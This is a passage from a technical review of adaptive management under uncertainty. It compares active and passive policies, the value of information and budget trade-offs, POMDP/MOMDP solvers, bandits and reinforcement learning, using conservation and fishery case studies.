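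When managers also used records of breeding success, the active policy left more nests open to hikers than the passive one did, to measure the disturbance. Using these records raised the total value by at most just over 4 per cent. The largest gains came when managers assigned little probability to moderate disturbance and split the rest between no disturbance and strong disturbance, a combination that Fackler and colleagues thought unlikely. Close agreement between active and passive policies can therefore mean that the available data are uninformative, even when better data would be worth collecting.

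The time horizon also matters, because a manager needs enough later decisions to make an experiment worthwhile. Hauser and Possingham's *Experimental or precautionary?* (2008) compared active and passive harvest policies for a hypothetical population over a range of horizons. Over short and medium horizons, the best active policy could be precautionary, choosing an action with known moderate benefits over one with slightly higher but uncertain expected benefits. As in the new salmon fishery, accounting for learning did not always favour experimenting. A short horizon may also be appropriate if the system could change before the manager can apply the lesson.

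### Paying for the experiment

The EVSI leaves out what a study costs. Bennett et al. (2018) warn that managers therefore can't use it directly to decide when to monitor and when to act. A June 2025 paper on testing wastewater for pathogens, *Optimal sampling frequency and site selection for wastewater and environmental surveillance*, subtracts the cost of sampling from the EVSI to get an expected net gain.

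Subtraction is not enough when one budget has to pay for both the trial and the management that follows. Moore, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Two-step adaptive management for choosing between two management actions*, analysed a manager who can first try two actions and then spends the rest of the budget on whichever looks better. The total expected benefit is:

L = E_u + EVSI + n₁m₁ + n₂m₂ − (C/B) E_s

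E_u is the expected benefit of spending the whole budget B on the action that looks better today. The manager tries n₁ units of the first action and n₂ of the second, with expected benefits of m₁ and m₂ per unit. C is the full cost of the trials, including monitoring, and E_s is what the whole budget would achieve if the trial results were free. The last term is the benefit the manager gives up by spending part of the budget on trials.

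For example, suppose a budget covers ten units of A or B, and monitoring one unit of B reveals which model is right. Spending everything on A gives 800. If monitoring is free, trying B once gives 800 + 200 + 75 − 100 = 975. If monitoring costs as much as one unit of management, the last term doubles and the total falls to 875. The trial is no longer worthwhile if monitoring costs more than 1.75 units of management.

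Moore and colleagues assumed that uncertainty about the two actions is normally distributed. Their formula for the EVSI then simplifies to:

EVSI = BΘ [φ(d) − d(1 − Φ(d))]

Here Θ is the standard deviation of the shift the trials may cause in the estimated difference between the two actions, and d is the present difference divided by Θ. The functions φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. When the two actions look equally good, the EVSI is about 0.40BΘ. It is about 79 per cent lower when the difference equals Θ and 98 per cent lower when the difference is twice Θ, because a trial is unlikely to change the choice when one action is already well ahead.

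The best share of the budget to spend on trials was usually below 20 per cent. In several special cases the formulas gave a maximum of one third, and the optimum occasionally exceeded this when monitoring was nearly free. Small projects should spend a larger share on learning than big ones, though less money in total. As the data become noisier, the best share rises at first because the manager needs more trials, then drops abruptly to zero. The manager does not need to know exactly where this drop occurs, because near that point a large trial and no trial give similar results.

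The model was applied to the hihi, an endangered New Zealand bird whose recovery programme depends on extra food. Managers were choosing between sugar water and a commercial food with a full range of nutrients, and they judged each diet by how much weight it added to 20-day-old nestlings. With a larger budget, it was best to run more trials but spend a smaller share of the money on them. The best share hardly depended on which diet looked better beforehand, or on whether staff would later have to feed the commercial food to nestlings by hand.

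These calculations need numerical predictions for every action, which many conservation programmes do not have. Constructed value of information uses scores instead. *Using constructed value of information to evaluate research needs* (2025) scores seven assumptions behind a plan to promote conservation through farm advisers around Chesapeake Bay. Each assumption is scored on the evidence for it, its relevance to the decision, and how far research could reduce the uncertainty. The greatest gains came from learning how to fit conservation incentives into the advisers' businesses, which incentives farmers would accept, and how to make the practices last.

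Keating‐Elske et al. (2026) used the same method in a workshop on an endangered butterfly. The participants first identified uncertainties that research might address. In a second round, they treated the problem as a decision under risk and compared their options with decision trees, which helped them act without waiting for more research.

### Two recent simulations

Active planning has a clearer advantage in some industrial problems. In *AI-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty for Mineral Processing Operations*, Xu, Eskanlou and colleagues (2025) simulated a flotation cell, which uses air bubbles to separate a mineral from crushed ore. An operator chooses the air flow and processing time for each of 100 batches, using a model that may be wrong.

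The first of three controllers optimised with a fixed model. The second, like a passive adaptive manager, refitted its model as data arrived. The third, a planner, solved the task as a POMDP and took account of what it could learn from each batch. In a test with a moderately accurate model, passive updating did not significantly improve on the fixed model, but the planner did better than both. The planner tried a wider range of settings than the passive controller, which kept returning to the same ones, and built a more accurate model.

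In a separate test, Xu and colleagues compared the fixed-model controller and the planner with a conventional controller. The figures are median gains in millions of dollars a year.

| Accuracy of the starting model | Fixed model | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| High | 119 | 95 |
| Medium | 126 | 129 |
| Low | 126 | 283 |

The planner did much better than the passive controller when the model was poor, but worse when the model was already good. This simulation favours exploring more than a fishery would, because a bad setting spoils only one batch. Exploration may not explain the whole difference between the two controllers, because the planner also accounted for random outcomes and the passive controller did not.

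A simulated radiotherapy problem gave the opposite result. Wang (2026), in *Separating active irradiation from passive outcome learning in radiotherapy*, asked whether doctors should vary the radiation plan to learn which of four models describes patients' responses. Varying the plan beat observing results under the best standard plan in three of nine conditions when the number of observations was fixed, but in none when the standard-plan strategy could stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough. Allowing one switch to an experimental plan then prevented at most 0.00004 more harmful events in 2,816 uses.

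Stopping decisions under this "passive" strategy took future learning into account, so the strategy was already partly active. The comparison shows that the experimental plans added little beyond this, and that an experiment can look valuable because the alternative is unnecessarily rigid.

### Agencies that avoid experiments

Even when the calculated gain is large, an agency may have good reasons of its own not to experiment. Johnson and Pine argue in *Governing for Learning* that adaptive management fails mainly because of what institutions reward. Their criticism comes from inside the field, since Fred Johnson also led the goose analysis. A deliberate experiment requires officials to admit uncertainty in public, and critics will blame them if it visibly fails. Agencies also tend to promote people for consistency and following procedure, so over time they acquire leaders who are poorly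 suited to experimenting. Walters had argued earlier that institutions avoid experimental policies, underfund monitoring, and lack the leadership to carry difficult programmes through.

Johnson and Pine propose questions for agencies to answer before calling a programme adaptive. These include whether the decision recurs, whether the agency has the legal authority to make it, whether monitoring can test the models' predictions, and whether the agency can change later decisions based on what it learns. If any answer is no, they recommend a different method.

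The value-of-information calculation can include some of these obstacles. Suppose an agency tries policy B but acts on a favourable result only with probability h, and otherwise goes back to A. The expected gain from the trial falls from 20γ to 20γh. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the trial is worth its cost of 5 only if h is just over a quarter or more. If the agency will never change its policy, h is zero and the trial is a waste, as Johnson and Pine's last question implies.

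If an agency would use the results but refuses certain experiments, an analyst can solve the problem again without those actions and report how much value is lost. Better monitoring can also make an experiment easier to accept. When Fackler and colleagues assumed that managers knew only the total number of successful eagle nests, the best way to learn was to protect all the occupied nests or none. Separate records for protected and unprotected nests allowed much milder experiments with almost the same overall value.

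None of this gives an official a personal reason to take the risk. An official whose career would suffer from a failed trial has a different objective from the one in these models.

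## Computing the policy, and the link to bandits and reinforcement learning

To use the belief-state equation, a manager needs a value for every combination of the system state x and the belief q, and q can take infinitely many values. Ecologists have usually handled this by running stochastic dynamic programming on a grid of beliefs. If each model's weight moves in steps of 0.05, the grid has 21 points for two models and 1,771 for four. For nine models, the number in the goose analysis, it has about 3.1 million, and the computer must work through all of them for every value of x.

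Bayes' rule also tends to produce beliefs that fall between the grid points. If a weight rises to 0.667, the program must estimate the value there from the values at 0.65 and 0.70. Much of the computation is also wasted. Chadès, Pascal and colleagues (2021) point out in *A primer on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs)* that a grid can include beliefs that no sequence of actions and observations could reach from the manager's starting belief.

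### Matching the method to the uncertainty

The best method depends on what the manager is unsure of. Chadès, Tarnopolskaya and colleagues, in *A comparison of adaptive management and real options approaches for environmental decisions*, separate model uncertainty from parameter uncertainty. Under model uncertainty, the manager has a short list of candidate models, such as a Ricker curve and a Beverton–Holt curve. Under parameter uncertainty, the manager knows the model's form but not the value of a parameter, such as a growth rate. Both kinds of uncertainty can be handled passively or actively.

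| | List of models | Continuous parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Hold the weights fixed, solve an MDP, then update | Hold the distribution fixed, solve an MDP, then update |
| Active | Add the weights to the state, and use a belief grid or a POMDP solver | Add the numbers that describe the distribution to the state, and use a conjugate prior or density projection |

A conjugate prior is a distribution that keeps its form when Bayes' rule updates it, so a few numbers always describe it exactly. Walters and Hilborn's normal distribution for the salmon parameters is an example. Many problems have no such prior. For these, density projection replaces each updated distribution with the closest member of a convenient family.

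Another option is to replace a parameter's continuous range with a few representative values, which turns uncertainty about the parameter into uncertainty about which of a few models is correct. Course slides from NIMBioS, an American institute for mathematical biology, call this the only tractable approach when several parameters are uncertain and managers need to test the main hypotheses.

### The true model as a hidden state

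Ecologists had noticed that active adaptive management resembled a POMDP, but Williams concluded in 2011 that the two were different. In *MOMDPs*, Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) showed that adaptive management with a list of models is a special case of a POMDP. The state has a visible part, x, and a hidden part, which is the identity of the true model. The hidden part never changes, and the manager learns about it only by watching x. Because only part of the state is hidden, the problem is a mixed observability Markov decision process (MOMDP), so managers can use solvers that robotics researchers had already built.

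These solvers don't store a separate value for each belief. They store plans, each with a list of what it would earn under each model. In the two-period A/B example, at a discount rate of 2 per cent, only two plans are ever best:

| Plan | Return if model 1 is right | Return if model 2 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Use A twice | 158.4 | 158.4 |
| Try B, then use the better policy for the model it reveals | 237.6 | 108.4 |

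If q is the probability of model 1, the first plan is worth 158.4 and the second is worth 108.4 + 129.2q. Both are straight lines in q, and the value function V(q) is the higher of the two at each q. The lines cross at q = 0.39. A passive manager would not choose B until q reached 0.56, so the active manager is probing when q is between 0.39 and 0.56.

Each row of returns is called an α-vector. With more models the lines become planes, but the analyst still multiplies each vector's entries by the weights q(k), adds them up, and follows the plan with the highest total. This representation is exact for a finite horizon, and a finite set of vectors can approximate the true infinite-horizon value as closely as desired.

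A solver builds new vectors from old ones by working backwards. It takes a state x and a belief q and considers each action a. For each possible next state x', it finds the stored vector that is best at the belief the manager would then hold. If α_{a,x'} is that vector, the new one is:

α_a(k) = R_k(x,a) + γ Σ_x' P_k(x'|x,a) α_{a,x'}(k)

The solver keeps the vector for the action with the highest weighted total. In the A/B example, the second-period vectors are (80, 80) for A and (120, 30) for B. After a trial of B, B's vector is best under model 1 and A's is best under model 2. The new vector is therefore (120 + 120γ, 30 + 80γ), the second row of the table.

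The solver made this calculation at one belief, but the vector gives the plan's value at every belief. Point-based solvers therefore update only a sample of beliefs, which they reach by simulating the system. SARSOP, one of the most efficient, concentrates on beliefs that a manager would reach under a nearly optimal policy.

Chadès and colleagues tested the approach on the Gouldian finch, a threatened bird in northern Australia. The population's chance of persisting is either low or high. Each year managers can do nothing, improve fire and grazing management, control feral cats, or provide nesting boxes. Four experts each supplied a model of how the birds would respond.

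Even on this small problem, an exact solver ran out of memory beyond five time steps. After about half an hour, the grid method's values were still changing by 1.28 from one iteration to the next, while those of MO-SARSOP, a version of SARSOP for mixed observability, were changing by 0.055. In another version of the problem, with 81 visible states and two experts, the grid method's values were changing by 3.84 after half an hour, while MO-SARSOP took 19 seconds to bring the change below 0.001.

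The simulations also showed that a manager did not always need to know which expert was right to choose the best action. Two of the experts favoured fire and grazing management. When one of them was right, the policy found the best action, and although it was hard to tell which of the two was right, this made little difference to the results. When the expert who favoured nesting boxes was right, the policy at first gave more weight to the expert who favoured cat control, because both experts predicted that controlling cats would work well. In the published run, the manager spent six years on other actions before settling mainly on nesting boxes.

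Chadès and colleagues proved that the new formulation is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In the worst case, it is as hard as a general POMDP. The improvement comes from approximate solvers that work well on many practical problems.

The same methods apply when the physical state is hidden. The 2021 primer gives the example of a Sumatran tiger reserve whose managers can't tell whether the tigers have died out. Ordinary management has a 1 per cent chance per year of detecting a surviving population, while a dedicated survey has a 78 per cent chance. A manager who starts out certain that the tigers are present would lower that probability to about 0.94 after a year of protection with no sighting. The solution needs 13 vectors and reduces to a simple rule.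 Managers stop protecting and start surveying after a certain number of years without a sighting, then give up if the surveys also find nothing.

### From hundreds of states to hundreds of thousands

According to Chadès and colleagues, earlier adaptive management studies handled fewer than 1,000 states and at most three models. The largest problem they knew of in 2015 had 800,000 states, three models and eight actions. It concerned shorebirds that migrate between East Asia and Australasia and are losing habitat to rising seas. Almost all of the growth was in the number of visible states, and the maximum number of models stayed at three.

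The shorebird work also dropped the assumption that the true model never changes. Nicol, Buffet and colleagues, in *Adaptive Management of Migratory Birds under Sea Level Rise*, objected that existing methods relied on this assumption even though ecological systems change. If the hidden model can change, the manager must adjust the weights on the models before looking at new data. For example, if a manager is certain of one model but there is a 10 per cent chance each period that conditions will shift to another, the manager's confidence has to fall to 90 per cent before the next observation, so learning never ends. Nicol (2015), in *Adapting environmental management to uncertain but inevitable change*, calculated that allowing for change would protect 25,000 more birds a year than the best approach that ignored it.

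When the true model is fixed, a solver can start from a better first guess. In *Fast-tracking stationary MOMDPs for adaptive management problems*, Peron, Bartlett and colleagues (2017) solve each model separately as an ordinary MDP, then calculate each resulting policy's value under the other models. The resulting vectors give a lower bound on the true value that is exact when the manager is certain of the model. In the A/B example, the starting policies are to use A twice or B twice. At even odds, the better of these is worth 14.6 less than the best adaptive plan, which the solver still has to find.

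Peron and colleagues applied this method to the Asian tiger mosquito, which has infested islands between Australia and New Guinea. Managers choose which islands to treat to delay the mosquito's arrival on the Australian mainland, and they have eight models of how it spreads. With seven islands, the new method raised MO-SARSOP's starting value from 11.7 to 16.7 years of delay and took six seconds longer to set up. Problems with more than nine of the 17 inhabited islands were still too large. Peron and colleagues add that if the gap between this starting value and an upper bound is small, a fixed policy may do well enough to make adaptive methods unnecessary.

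### Policies that managers can read

A near-optimal solution can still be of little use to the managers who have to carry it out. In the primer, one solution to the four-expert finch problem contains 18,815 vectors. Each vector is a step in a flow chart that gives managers an action and, depending on what they then observe, the next step to follow.

*K-N-MOMDPs* (Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms that select a small number of vectors while losing as little value as possible. They cut one finch solution from 11,644 vectors to six and kept at least 98 per cent of its value. Under the reduced solution, if persistence is low, the manager starts with fire and grazing management and continues it if persistence becomes high. If persistence stays low, the manager tries cat control, and returns to fire and grazing management if that fails too. The manager uses nesting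 boxes when persistence improves under fire and grazing management but then falls again.

The method can also merge visible states. In a problem about releasing modified mosquitoes to prevent dengue fever, Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues reduced 100 levels of mosquito abundance to eight, and kept at least 91 per cent of the value with eight vectors. Managers starting from the assumed initial conditions would use only four of them. The algorithms need a solution to the full problem first, and they work only on relatively small problems.

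A short policy may still rest on poor models. Pascal, Akian and colleagues, in *A Universal 2-state n-action Adaptive Management Solver*, replaced the experts' models for the finch with a set built without expert opinion. With two states and four actions, there are only 16 possible policies for a known model, so they built one representative model for each policy. When they drew the finches' true response at random, the policy based on the experts' models earned 78 per cent less than the optimum over the long run, while theirs earned 20 per cent less.

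That test puts the experts at a disadvantage because it treats every possible response as equally likely, which ignores anything they know about finches. But their policy also did worse when one of them was exactly right. When the expert who favoured nesting boxes had the true model, the experts' policy fell 28 per cent short, compared with 4 per cent for the policy based on the 16 models. Pascal and colleagues attribute this to the other experts' influence, which made nesting boxes a last resort.

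Managers who distrust the weights can instead look for a maxi-min policy, as in the goose analysis. In a multi-environment POMDP, the planner applies this criterion to the same list of hidden models. In the A/B example, using A twice guarantees 158.4 and trying B guarantees only 108.4, so a maxi-min planner uses A twice and doesn't experiment.

### Two treatments as a bandit

The simplest problems of this kind have no changing physical state. Chadès and colleagues describe one that McCarthy and Possingham posed in 2007, in which a manager chooses between two actions with unknown probabilities of success. With one trial per period, this is the Bayesian two-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines.

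A beta distribution describes the manager's belief about each treatment's success rate. Its two parameters act as running counts of successes and failures, and its mean is the first divided by the sum of both. A manager who considers every success rate equally likely starts with Beta(1,1), which has a mean of 0.5. One success changes it to Beta(2,1), with a mean of 0.67, while one failure changes it to Beta(1,2), with a mean of 0.33. The counts take the place of the weights q, so the belief-state equation applies directly.

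With many treatments the equation becomes unmanageable. If each of ten treatments could have 100 different records, there would be 10²⁰ combinations. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that the manager can avoid this by calculating one number for each treatment from its own record. This number, the Gittins index, is the guaranteed return per period at which the manager would be indifferent between taking the guarantee for ever and trying the treatment first, with the option of switching to the guarantee later. Choosing the treatment with the highest index is optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, a treatment with a Beta(1,1) record has an index of about 0.703, so the manager should choose it over one known to work 70 per cent of the time, even though its own expected success rate is 50 per cent.

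The proof requires that treatments not in use stay unchanged and that results from one treatment give no information about the others. A fishery breaks the first condition because a heavy catch this year leaves fewer fish to breed, which changes what a light catch can yield next year. All catch levels draw on the same stock, so the manager can't value each one separately and has to solve the full equation. The second condition often fails too, since one year's spawning gives evidence about recruitment at other stock sizes.

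### Reinforcement learning with few years of data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with learning how to act from experience. Its Bayesian form includes the problem that active adaptive managers face, under the name of the Bayes-adaptive MDP. In a common version, the belief consists of counts n(x,a,x') of how often action a has led from state x to state x', including some starting counts to represent prior knowledge. If n' is the set of counts after adding the latest observation, then:

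V(x,n) = max_a [ R(x,a) + γ Σ_x' P(x'|x,a,n) V(x',n') ]

The predicted probability P(x'|x,a,n) is the count for x' divided by the total for that state and action. The resulting equation is the belief-state equation with n in place of q, and it is just as hard to solve. Pascal and colleagues ran a closely related method on the finch problem, where two states and four actions require 16 counts. In an hour, the method could plan only five time steps ahead.

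Counts also make poor use of scarce data. A fishery with 100 possible stock sizes and ten catch levels would need 100,000 counts, one for each combination of current stock size, catch level and next year's stock size, and 50 years of fishing would add to at most 50 of them. The Ricker curve has only two parameters, so each year's result improves its predictions for every stock size, although the curve itself may be wrong.

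Most reinforcement learning algorithms explore by simpler rules instead of solving this equation. Thompson sampling draws a model at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. In the A/B example at even odds, it tries B half the time, whatever the discount rate and however many periods remain. In the final period, its expected reward is 2.5 lower than that of the Bayesian optimum, which chooses A, because nobody can use the information gained by trying B.

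Confidence-bound rules add a bonus to each action's estimated return, and the bonus is larger for actions with fewer trials. UCB1, a standard rule of this kind, adds √(2 ln t / n) to the observed success rate of a treatment used in n of the t trials so far. Suppose a manager who runs one trial a year has tried one treatment 15 times and another five times. The bonuses are 0.63 and 1.09, so after 20 years the manager would still be exploring heavily, choosing the less familiar treatment unless its observed success rate is at least 0.46 lower.

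Such rules come with guarantees about regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best action. For UCB1, the standard upper bound on expected regret grows with the logarithm of the number of trials, so the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero. But for two treatments whose success rates differ by 0.1, the bound over 30 trials is about 272 lost successes, while a manager who chose the worse treatment every time would expect to lose only three. The bound stays above the expected loss from always choosing the worse treatment until about 7,100 trials. A website can run that many trials in a day, but a fishery gets only one a year, so the guarantee is of little use there, although the rule may do much better than its guarantee.

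Regret guarantees for systems with a changing state usually also assume that the controller can recover from its mistakes, but an overfished stock may not recover. Pascal and colleagues say that adaptive managers calculate a policy in advance because they have too little data to learn by extensive trial and error, as conventional reinforcement learning does.

Reinforcement learning can still help with that calculation if the trials are run in a simulator. An analyst can draw a model at random according to q, simulate a fishery under it, and repeat this many times while an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average return. If the policy can respond to the whole history of catches and stock sizes, this average is the quantity that the belief-state equation maximises, so a well-trained policy approximates the active optimum, including any probing. This method can handle continuous states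 that would require too large a grid. But the simulations provide no new evidence about the real fishery, so the method relies on the simulated fisheries resembling the real one and on q giving them sensible probabilities.
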